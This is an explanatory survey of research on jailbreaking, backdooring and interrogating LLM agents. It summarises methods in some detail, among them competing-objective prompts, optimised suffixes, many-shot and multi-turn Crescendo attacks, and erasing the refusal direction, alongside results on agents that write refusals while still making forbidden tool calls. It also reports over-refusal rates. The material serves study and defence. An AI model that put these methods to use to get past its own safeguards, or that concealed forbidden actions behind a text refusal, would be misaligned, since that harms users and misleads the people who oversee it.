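# Jailbreak, backdoor and model-interrogation attacks on LLM agents

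## What is an LLM agent, and how do the three attacks differ?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An LLM agent is a system that uses an LLM to choose actions. It plans, calls software tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes it as a system "whose core decision module is an LLM" and says it acts in an external environment and adapts to what it observes there. The environment is everything the agent reads from or acts on, such as web pages, files, emails and other agents.

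Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. Jailbreaks and model interrogation are ways of getting around that training, and a backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the system beforehand. A successful attack on a chatbot produces harmful text, while one on an agent can also make it take harmful actions, such as sending an email or making a payment.

### One task, step by step

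*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as hybrid software, meaning ordinary programs wrapped around one or more models. If a user asks an agent to book a train and a hotel in Lisbon for under €600, a planner breaks the task into steps and an actor carries them out. In simple agents, one model does both jobs.

The surrounding program first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds with a plan to check the traveller's preferences, search for trains, compare hotels and book. For the first step, the program looks in the agent's memory, finds a note that this user avoids early departures, and adds it to the prompt. The model then writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its settings,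 in this case a train search and the dates. The model cannot run the search itself, so the program runs it, adds the timetable to the end of the text so far, and sends everything back to the model, which picks the next step. Kim and colleagues distinguish retrieval tools, such as the train search, which only collect information, from execution tools, such as booking, which change something in the world.

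Commercial agents work this way too. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the program appends each tool call and piece of reasoning to the initial prompt and passes the longer prompt back to the model, until the model signals that it has finished (InfoQ, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up its context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once.

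This design puts the hotel's web page, which a stranger wrote, in the same stretch of text as the user's budget and the developer's rules. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, traces many security problems in LLM applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the problem to SQL injection, a flaw in which a database runs commands typed into a form field. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) notes that tool results usually return to the prompt with no mark of how far to trust them. Agents should trust the developer more than the user, and the user more than a web page, but most implicitly give the web page high trust.

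### Tokens, logits and safety training

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens. The software picks a token, usually one with a high probability, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process produces tool calls as well as sentences.

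Suppose a model could start its reply to a harmful request with only three words, "Sorry", "That" and "Sure", with logits of 4, 2 and 0. The formula gives them probabilities of about 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The model will usually start with "Sorry", but it can still start with "Sure".

Safety training makes a model more likely to answer a harmful request with "Sorry". In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across huge amounts of internet text, which leaves it with abilities that the developer may not want. In the typical pipeline that Vassilev and colleagues describe, developers then fine-tune the model on examples of ideal answers. Next, they train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and use reinforcement learning to train the first model to give answers that score well. Much of this teaches the model to be useful in general, and the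 safety part teaches it to refuse.

The training does not reliably erase the underlying knowledge. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Make Them Spill the Beans! Coercive Knowledge Extraction from (Production) LLMs*, found that when a model refuses, a harmful answer often remains among the lower-ranked tokens. Chu also notes that developers do this training on single-turn exchanges, which are very different from a long agent run.

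### What the attacker controls, and when

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model or agent to do what its safety training or safety policy forbids. The attacker controls the input and acts while the system is running, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

To create a backdoor, an attacker plants material in the training data, tampers with the weights or writes something into the agent's stored memory in advance. The resulting behaviour stays dormant until a particular trigger appears, which can be a word, a phrase, an image or a situation. For example, a booking agent might behave perfectly for months, then send the payment to the wrong company whenever a particular city comes up. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or people would notice. Many developers build on models that someone else trained, which gives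 attackers an opportunity to plant backdoors.

Kim and colleagues separate planted memories from planted training data, listing memory poisoning and model poisoning as different attacks. They assign both to an internal adversary who can already reach the agent's components, which they consider the strongest and least practical assumption. This seems to understate the risk of memory poisoning, since Chu's survey includes an attack, MINJA, that inserts text into an agent's memory through ordinary queries.

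In model interrogation, the attacker asks the question plainly and interferes with the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the term, force the model to output some lower-ranked tokens at a few points, after which it tends to continue in the same direction. They liken a jailbreak to delicate questioning and their own method to coercion. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) nevertheless classifies interrogation as a jailbreak that exploits the model. That is fair if the attacker's goal defines the category, since both attacks aim at forbidden output. For defence, the attacker's means matter more, because a filter that looks for disguised prompts will miss a plainly worded question.

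The attacks also need different access. An attacker with black-box access sees only the output text, and one with soft-label access also sees the token scores. An attacker with white-box access has the weights. Researchers draw these boundaries differently. Zhang and colleagues call their setting "soft-label black-box", whereas *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies any attack that uses logits as white-box. Commercial services also differ in the access they give, and some let customers see token probabilities or adjust the scores.

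The last column of the table draws on Chu, who sorts attacks by the time between planting a payload and the harm it causes. That delay can fall within one model call, last for a session, or span several sessions through memory. It has no fixed limit for a payload in the weights, because the trigger may take thousands of sessions to appear or may never appear.

| Attack | Access needed | Moment of attack | Persistence |
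|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Black-box is enough | While the agent runs | Usually one exchange; longer if the text stays in the prompt |
| Backdoor in the model | Some control over training data or weights | Before deployment | Dormant in the weights until the trigger appears |
| Backdoor in memory | A way to get text into memory or a document store | An earlier session | Across sessions, while the entry remains |
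| Model interrogation | Soft-label access plus control over token choice, or white-box | While the model writes its answer | One answer |

### Learned behaviour and the routes to it

All three are algorithm-level attacks that exploit behaviour the model has learned, whereas an ordinary software attack exploits a mistake in the code. Vassilev and colleagues define their field as the study of attacks on the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning. By contrast, *Summoning Demons* (2017) describes a search for coding bugs in popular machine-learning software that an attacker could exploit with a malicious input, skewing the results without touching the learning method. The search found several bugs, and the work led to patches.

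Developers can retrain a model against a known jailbreak prompt, and Zhang and colleagues observe that providers often do so quickly. But there is no faulty line of code to patch, and new prompts keep appearing. Agents also have ordinary software bugs. Kim and colleagues list recent incidents that include both flaws that let attackers run their own code on the system and prompt injections that exposed private code repositories.

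It also helps to distinguish a weakness inside the model from the route an attacker uses to reach it. Complying with a cleverly reworded request is a weakness. The chat box, the hotel's web page, the memory store and a message from another agent are routes, and an attacker may be able to exploit the same weakness through any of them. *Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) classifies threats by the roles of the input and the model, since a model's output depends on both. It puts jailbreaks under problematic inputs and backdoors under a combination of input and model. The classification of backdoors is clearly right, but that of jailbreaks is more doubtful, since a jailbreak prompt has no effect on a model without a matching weakness.

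Routes can make a weakness worse. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes an experiment in which the attack's success rate rose significantly with the number of cooperating agents. Routes also determine which defences can help. Chu proves that a defence which inspects only one layer of an agent does not help against an attack whose payload is entirely in another. The proof follows almost immediately from its assumption that the layers share nothing, but the practical advice is sound, because cleaning up web pages will not remove a backdoor from the weights.

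### When an injection counts as a jailbreak

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction planted in content the agent reads, which the agent then follows as if the user had given it. For example, hidden text on the Lisbon hotel's page could make the agent pick that hotel over a cheaper one. It could also make the agent email the traveller's passport scan to an outsider, which the agent's safety policy forbids.

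Only the second case is a jailbreak under Mia and colleagues' rule. They count an injection as a jailbreak if it bypasses an explicit safety policy of the model or agent, regardless of where the text came from, but not if it merely redirects an authorised task.

It does matter to Vassilev and colleagues, whose glossary defines a jailbreak as a direct attack, meaning one by the system's main user, so neither hotel page would qualify. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", insists that it and jailbreaking "are not the same thing". *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, in which prompt injection attacks an application by joining untrusted text to the developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model.

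Mia and colleagues' rule suits agents best, because it is based on what the agent ends up doing. But under this rule, whether a hijacked booking is a jailbreak depends on whether someone wrote down a policy against it, so two agents could do the same thing and get different labels. Jailbreak rates from papers that define jailbreaks differently are not directly comparable.

### Measuring success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wanted. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Mia and colleagues compute both as percentages:

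ASR = harmful requests that got harmful help ÷ all harmful requests × 100

Over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests × 100

A partial refusal of a harmless request counts as a refusal. Suppose an agent receives 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones. If it helps with 14 of the harmful requests, its ASR is 7%. If it refuses 20 of the harmless ones and partly refuses another 5, its over-refusal rate is 10%. Either rate is easy to bring to zero by letting the other rise. An agent that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but an over-refusal rate of 100%, and two of the defences that Mia and colleagues tested rejected every harmless prompt.

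The definition of harmful help matters a good deal. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a question about laundering money gets a reply about sorting the notes by colour and pre-treating the stains. Classifiers typically mark such a reply as toxic, though it is no use to a criminal. Mia and colleagues count a response as harmful help only if it gives meaningful assistance.

The two formulas have a further problem for agents: they measure only the final response, and a model can write a refusal but still make the forbidden tool call. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found instances of this in every model it tested, and *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found open-weight models refusing in text after they had already made the call. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found the mismatch in up to 66% of the requests refused in chat.

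In the earlier example, the agent refused 186 of the 200 harmful requests in text and openly complied with the other 14. If it made a forbidden tool call in 30 of the refused cases and in all 14 of the others, the ASR is still 7% when counted by text answers, but 22% (44 of 200) when counted by tool calls. *Mind the GAP* therefore uses the absence of any forbidden tool call as its main measure of safety, and separately records how often a text refusal accompanies a forbidden call. A low figure on the second measure can mislead, because a model that never refuses in text scores zero.

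Even a count of tool calls can miss unsafe content. Mia and colleagues also check the agent's plans and memory, which may be unsafe even when the final answer is safe. A malicious note that the agent saves while booking the Lisbon trip does no harm that day, but the program may paste it into the prompt for the next trip.

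## How does a jailbreak get past a model's safety training?

Safety training makes a harmful answer less likely but leaves the model able to write one, and a jailbreak makes that answer likely again. Researchers have looked for the cause in the training's goals, the tokens it changes, and the model's internal activations. Their explanations overlap, and none is complete. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the reasons "insufficiently understood".

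### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes, the first of which they call competing objectives. Developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two goals against the third. For example, the prompt may tell the model to begin its reply by agreeing enthusiastically. Training rewards the model for following harmless-looking instructions like this one, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely comes after an agreement.

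To test the idea, they changed only the part of the prompt that should matter. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of them when the prompt told it to open agreeably, but to 6% when the prompt told it to open with a neutral greeting. A second prompt, which banned the usual wording of refusals, got harmful answers to 25% of the requests, compared with 0% when its rules were reversed. These percentages represent seven successes against two and eight against none, which are too few to measure the differences precisely.

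The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard way to encode data as letters and digits, and asked for encoded answers. GPT-4 complied with 34% of these requests, compared with 3% in plain English. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% of the Base64 requests, because it mostly could not read the encoding, and 91% of its replies were unclear. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not solve the problem, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

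Training against particular attacks helped only with those attacks. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play prompt, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks compared worked on it, and the same was true of GPT-4.

These models are long out of date, but newer models still show the mismatch. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) combines attack techniques that a model resists individually, on the hypothesis that safety training did not cover the combination. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) measures the mismatch more clearly by scattering the parts of a harmful request through a long text, so that the model has to work out the goal. Two kinds of extra safety training made a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model respond safely to every openly stated request, but it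 remained less reliable when it had to infer the goal. Its rate of refusing harmless requests also rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with one method and to 36.4% with the other.

Mismatched generalisation is the stronger explanation because it predicts where a model will fail. Competing objectives is looser, since almost any successful jailbreak can be described afterwards as helpfulness outweighing safety. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm both causes only indirectly because they had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude.

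### Safety training that changes only the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, worked with open-weight models, so they could compare each one before and after training. They took 330 harmful instructions and generated a harmful answer to each with a jailbroken model. They then fed these answers, token by token, to the trained and untrained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. At every position they compared the probabilities that the two versions gave to the next token, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

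D = Σᵢ p(i) × log( p(i) / q(i) )

Here p(i) is the trained model's probability for token i, and q(i) is the untrained model's. In the earlier three-word example, the trained model gave "Sorry", "That" and "Sure" probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% as the first token. If the untrained model gave them 10%, 30% and 60%, the divergence at that token would be about 1.7. If both models gave the same probabilities for the tenth token, the divergence there would be zero.

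In both models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer is under way, the trained model continues it much as the untrained one would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. Consistent with this, they found that making the untrained Llama start with a refusal phrase cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%.

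The probability of a whole answer shows why so small a change can look sufficient:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely just by making the model unlikely to begin one. The usual training methods do little to change what follows a harmful opening. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model produces, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, the later tokens of a harmful answer receive almost no correction.

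To fix this, Qi and colleagues propose training on those unnatural examples, in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. They further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of them, mixed with ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The table gives the attack success rates before and after. In the first two rows, the attacker supplies the start of the answer, a technique closely related to model interrogation.

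| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string, first test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised string, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, first test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings, second test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The training made the model slightly less useful, lowering its win rate against an older reference model from 51.8% to 49.5%. Attacks that supply the opening of the model's answer, which the training had covered, succeeded less than 5% of the time. The training also helped a great deal against changed sampling settings, which it had not covered. It helped least against optimised strings, which still succeeded almost one time in five.

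Shallowness also helps explain why a little further training can undo a model's safety. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, the success rate of attacks on it rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens. In a separate test, the rate after harmful fine-tuning was 88.9%, but only 4.6% when training penalized changes to the first five tokens.

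*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this and adds no independent confirmation. Its own model writes an assessment of the request, then a token that determines whether it answers. This spreads the difference between the trained and untrained versions across the assessment.

### The refusal direction

As a model processes text, it represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers, called activations. Such a list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, and subtracted:

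r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

The result, r, is a direction in that space. Each of 13 open-weight chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, had one such direction that controlled refusal. Erasing it from the activations made the models answer harmful requests that they would normally have refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to give the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

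Erasing the direction requires white-box access. Doing so barely changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics, but lowered scores on a test of truthfulness by a few points. An attacker could therefore turn off refusal in these models while leaving their other abilities mostly intact.

Arditi and colleagues also examined how one optimised string worked on Qwen 1.8B. Harmful requests strongly activated the refusal direction, and adding a random string made little difference. Adding the optimised string reduced the activation to about the level of a harmless request. Certain attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, normally drew on the harmful instruction but drew mostly on the optimised string when it was present. This is direct evidence of a mechanism, but it comes from one string and one small model.

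In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including unsafe requests, incomplete requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Yet pushing the activations along any of them had much the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. A single direction can evidently control refusal even though the model has no single representation of it. *Minionese* (2026) describes related work that found families of directions for controlling refusal.

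A model's activations also seem to represent harmfulness separately from refusal. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B during successful jailbreaks. Prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, while requests disguised as computer code suppressed both. The first pattern fits competing objectives and the second fits mismatched generalisation, so the two causes that Wei and colleagues inferred from models' behaviour may correspond to different changes in the activations.

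Prompts rewritten by another model suppressed the harmfulness signal but activated refusal, and the models complied anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the refusal direction alone determines whether a model refuses. The harmfulness signal returned while the models were writing their harmful answers, though more weakly for the code disguise. Chua and colleagues therefore trained the models to activate the two signals together, both when reading a request and when answering it. This cut the average attack success rate to less than a quarter of its original level in both models.

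### Tests on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which should give them a chance to recover from a bad start. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that the models seldom do. From the activations at the first token of the chain, a simple classifier predicted whether each of four open-weight models would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% (guessing would give 50%). The outcome rarely changed when a model completed the same first fifth of a chain several times. For 70% to 97% of prompts, the models made the same decision whether they thought first or answered immediately. Thinking did not improve both attack success and over-refusal in any model. Three models became more compliant, and GPT-OSS-20B became less compliant.

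Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, attribute a larger role in refusal to the chain of thought. They generated five chains for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed with one another much more than answers from different chains. In a distilled model, trained to imitate a larger model's output, the first sentence of the chain often determined whether the model complied. Two openings with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, the decision to comply or refuse formed more gradually.

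The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Ri and colleagues averaged over large sets of prompts, including many whose outcome was never in doubt. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the turning point only in prompts where different chains of thought had led to different outcomes. Thinking probably matters in close cases and rarely reverses a decision elsewhere. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that erasing the refusal direction worked less reliably on reasoning models and typically lowered their performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Refusal is harder to separate from other abilities in these models than in older chat models.

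Some reasoning models fail at the end of their chain of thought instead. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a model's activations to estimate how strongly it was inclined to refuse at each token. In models with weak safety training, the estimate stayed high through most of the thinking, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. When the researchers disabled a small set of attention heads that lowered the estimate, attack success fell below 10%. Better-aligned models, including versions of Phi and Qwen3, showed little or no drop in the estimate.

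These experiments require access to a model's activations or control over its chain of thought, and the makers of the leading closed models generally give outsiders neither. It is therefore an open question whether the strongest current models are shallow in the same way. They readily refuse plain harmful requests, but this does not settle the question, because Mia and colleagues found that strong refusal of such requests did not imply resistance to jailbreaks in smaller open-weight models.

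### The main families of jailbreak

Jailbreaks differ in how the attacker produces the input. Most comparisons between models date from 2023 and 2024, so they are useful for comparing families but much less useful for estimating current success rates.

| Family | Access needed | Transfer between models |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written framing | Black-box | Depends on what each developer has trained against |
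| Rewriting by another model | Black-box | Partial, but the attacker can repeat the process on each new model |
| Optimised strings | White-box to create, black-box to reuse | Very uneven |
| Many examples in a long context | Black-box, with a long context window | Similar effects on several models |
| Gradual requests over several turns | Black-box | The approach carries over, but each conversation depends on the model's replies |

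In a hand-written jailbreak, the attacker gives the model a harmful request along with a role to play, a respectable purpose or rules about how to answer. Wei and colleagues tested a popular role-play template that worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of those to GPT-4, but on none of those to Claude v1.3.

Another model can rewrite the request. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) had one model propose a prompt, sent it to the target model, and used a judge to decide whether the reply was harmful. If it was not, the attacking model received the reply and tried again. With at most 90 attempts per request, the method succeeded on 88% of requests to the open-weight model Vicuna, 73% to Gemini Pro, 48% to GPT-4, 4% to Llama-2 and none to Claude 2. Of the prompts that worked on Vicuna, 27% also worked on GPT-4.

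Optimised strings look like gibberish to a person. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, added a string to the end of a harmful request and adjusted it to make the model as likely as possible to begin its reply by agreeing. The objective covers only that opening, not the harmful content that follows, so the attack relies on the shallowness of safety training that Qi and colleagues later measured. Adjusting the string this way requires gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output, and computing them requires the model's weights.

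The finished string, however, can be tried on any model. Zou and colleagues optimised strings on open-weight models and reported success rates of up to 84% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% against Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% against Claude. They suggest that the GPT models were more exposed because Vicuna, one of the models they optimised on, had been trained on ChatGPT's output. When Chao and colleagues transferred strings from Vicuna, they succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 4% on GPT-4. They tested a later version of GPT-4 and used a different judge. When they compared judges, the rule-based one from Zou and colleagues' work wrongly counted 23% of harmless results as jailbreaks, compared with 7% for the judge they chose.

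Long context windows made many-shot jailbreaking possible. The prompt contains a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and the model continues the pattern. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and confirmed an earlier finding that the effect follows a power law. Each time the number of examples doubles, the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer falls by about the same factor, which means the answer becomes more probable. According to *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), the examples gradually move the model's activations away from the region associated with refusal, much as fine-tuning would.

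*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that context length mattered most. Even repeated examples or random filler text could get past the safety training, so learning from the examples cannot be the whole explanation. The results suggest that refusal becomes less reliable in very long contexts.

Gradual attacks spread the harmful request over a conversation. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024) introduced Crescendo, which starts with an innocent question on a related topic and builds each new request on the model's previous reply. The user may never state the harmful goal outright. People are also good at writing multi-turn jailbreaks by hand, and *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes a collection of 537.

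*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) uses a model's activations to offer a possible explanation for why these jailbreaks work. By the end of a Crescendo conversation, the activations for the harmful reply were closer to those for harmless text than to those for harmful text. The same final request without the earlier turns produced different activations. Crescendo also got past circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own harmful activations. The defence failed because it was trained on single requests, and the activations in a long conversation were too different.

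## Why do agents carry out requests that the same model refuses in chat?

Most of the text in an agent's prompt comes from tools and from its own earlier steps, so its work looks even less like a single request than a long conversation does. When researchers gave the same model similar harmful requests in chat and as an agent, it usually refused less often as an agent. In these tests, the harmful request comes from the user; instructions that a third party plants in a web page are a separate problem.

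### The gap between chat and agent

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful behaviours for agents that operate a web browser. *A Survey on Agentic Security* reports that the attack success rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o was 12% in chat, 74% when the researchers asked a browser agent running on the same model directly, without a jailbreak, and 100% when they combined several jailbreaks. Kumar and colleagues also found that when people reworded the requests, the GPT-4o agent pursued 98 of the 100 behaviours, and an agent running on o1-preview, an early reasoning model, pursued 63.

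Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, found a smaller gap. They wrote chat versions of their agent tasks that a model could answer without tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests and 50.0% of the agent requests, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%. All the paper's percentages in this comparison correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 44, so the gap for Claude is probably about three tasks.

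Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, tested seven models on openly malicious programming requests, with and without OpenHands, an open-source coding agent program. Attack success rose for six of the seven models when they ran as agents, and the average rate across all seven rose from 31.4% to 44.8%, a factor of about 1.4. The mean of the seven models' individual ratios is higher, at 1.6, because models that started with low rates pull it up. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 34.1% to 15.0%, but the model had not become more cautious. As an agent it still agreed to about 35% of the requests, then often asked a clarifying question that nobody in the automated test could answer, and wrote no code.

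| Test | Model | Chat | Agent | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART | GPT-4o | 12% | 74% | Successful attacks |
| AgentHarm | GPT-4o | 27.3% | 50.0% | Requests not refused |
| AgentHarm | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5% | 11.4% | Requests not refused |
| Web-agent component study | GPT-4o | 0% | 46.7% | Requests not refused |
| Coding agents | Average of seven models | 31.4% | 44.8% | Successful attacks |

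The fourth row comes from *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed the components of a web agent to find out which ones caused the gap. Across the three tests that include GPT-4o, its gap ranges from 23 to 62 percentage points. The tests used different requests and agent programs, so no single number describes how much safety a model loses when it is used as an agent.

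### Whether jailbroken agents stay competent

A jailbreak might make an agent agree to a harmful task but leave it too incoherent to do any damage. AgentHarm can detect this because it scores how much of the task the agent completes. It has 110 basic behaviours in 11 categories of harm, including fraud, cybercrime, harassment and disinformation, and variants bring the total to 440 tasks. Each behaviour requires two to eight simulated tools, usually in a fixed order, with the result of one call feeding into the next. In one fraud task, the agent has to find a seller of fake passports and email an order. Every task has a harmless counterpart, in this case emailing a consulate about a lost passport.

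Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a checklist for each task, with items such as whether the agent called the right tools and emailed the right person. The harm score is the average share of these checks that the agent passes. A second model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is on topic.

The table shows results for five of the 15 models. The researchers took a single jailbreak template from earlier work on chatbots, adapted it slightly and tuned it mostly on one example.

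| Model | Harm score, plain request | Harm score, jailbreak | Jailbreak, refused tasks left out | Score on harmless twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 72.7% | 84.2% | 89.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 68.7% | 81.9% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 56.1% | 58.1% | 64.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% | 4.3% | 41.5% | 38.6% |

The last two columns are close for every model, so the jailbreak reduced the agents' competence little or not at all. A jailbreak was hardly necessary for Mistral Large 2, which refused only 1.1% of the plain requests. Llama's harm score was low partly because it refused about nine requests in ten and partly because it was bad at calling tools, as its score on the harmless tasks shows. A more capable Llama with the same refusal rate would have had a higher harm score.

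An attacker can also retry a task and keep the best result. When Andriushchenko and colleagues did this with five attempts per task and more random sampling, the jailbreak's harm score rose from 70.7% to 83.7% for GPT-4o and from 65.1% to 79.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These easy tasks with pretend tools show that a jailbroken agent can chain a few calls together, but not that it could commit a fraud from start to finish. Code provides a stricter test because it either runs or doesn't. In Saha and colleagues' benchmark, agents that started with an empty folder produced harmful code for 57.8% of requests, averaged over seven models, but harmful code that ran without errors for only 27.2%. When the folder held one unfinished malicious file for the agent to complete, agents produced harmful code for 71.2% of requests and harmful code that ran for 4.3%, averaged over six of the models. In about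 half of these runs, the agent failed at least once to edit the file. With a complete malicious project that lacked one function, the same six models averaged 74.1% and 31.3%. Even code that runs without errors may fail to do what the attacker wanted.

Some chat jailbreaks work poorly on agents. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues tested a self-driving model, a wheeled robot and a commercial robot dog on seven dangerous actions each, with five attempts per action. Chao and colleagues' automated rewriting method for chatbots succeeded in 9, 5 and 17 of the 35 attempts, respectively. It often produced commands that the robot could not carry out. RoboPAIR, Robey and colleagues' adaptation of the method for robots, succeeded in all 35 attempts on each system. For the self-driving model, success meant only a written plan to drive dangerously, but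 the robot dog physically performed the actions.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes attacks like RoboPAIR as needing a lot of computation and significant access to the target. Robey and colleagues' attack on the robot dog doesn't match that description. They could reach the dog only by voice command, and their prompts took at most ten rounds to find.

### Safety training that covers mostly chat

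The most common explanation is that developers train models to refuse in chat, and this training transfers poorly to tool use. This is a case of the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described. Andriushchenko and colleagues favour this explanation because all four models they compared refused more requests without a jailbreak in chat than as agents. With the jailbreak added, three of the four still did, but Claude 3 Haiku refused 90.9% of the agent tasks and 72.7% of the chat ones. The pattern is therefore less uniform than their summary suggests.

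Forcing a model to call a tool can also make it refuse less. Some providers let developers require a tool call. With this setting, Claude 3 Haiku's harm score on AgentHarm rose from 11.1% to 33.9% without any jailbreak, and its refusal rate fell from 83.7% to 63.3%. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that a forced call may have the same effect as supplying the start of the model's answer. If refusal depends largely on the first few tokens, as Qi and colleagues found in older models, a model that has to open its reply with a tool call is less likely to refuse.

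The results for Claude 3 Opus are a reason for some caution about this. Its harm score doubled from 14.4% to 29.5%, but its refusal rate barely changed, from 85.2% to 84.5%. Much of the higher score must therefore have come from runs that the judge counted as refusals. Opus apparently made the compulsory call, earned partial credit for it, and then refused to continue.

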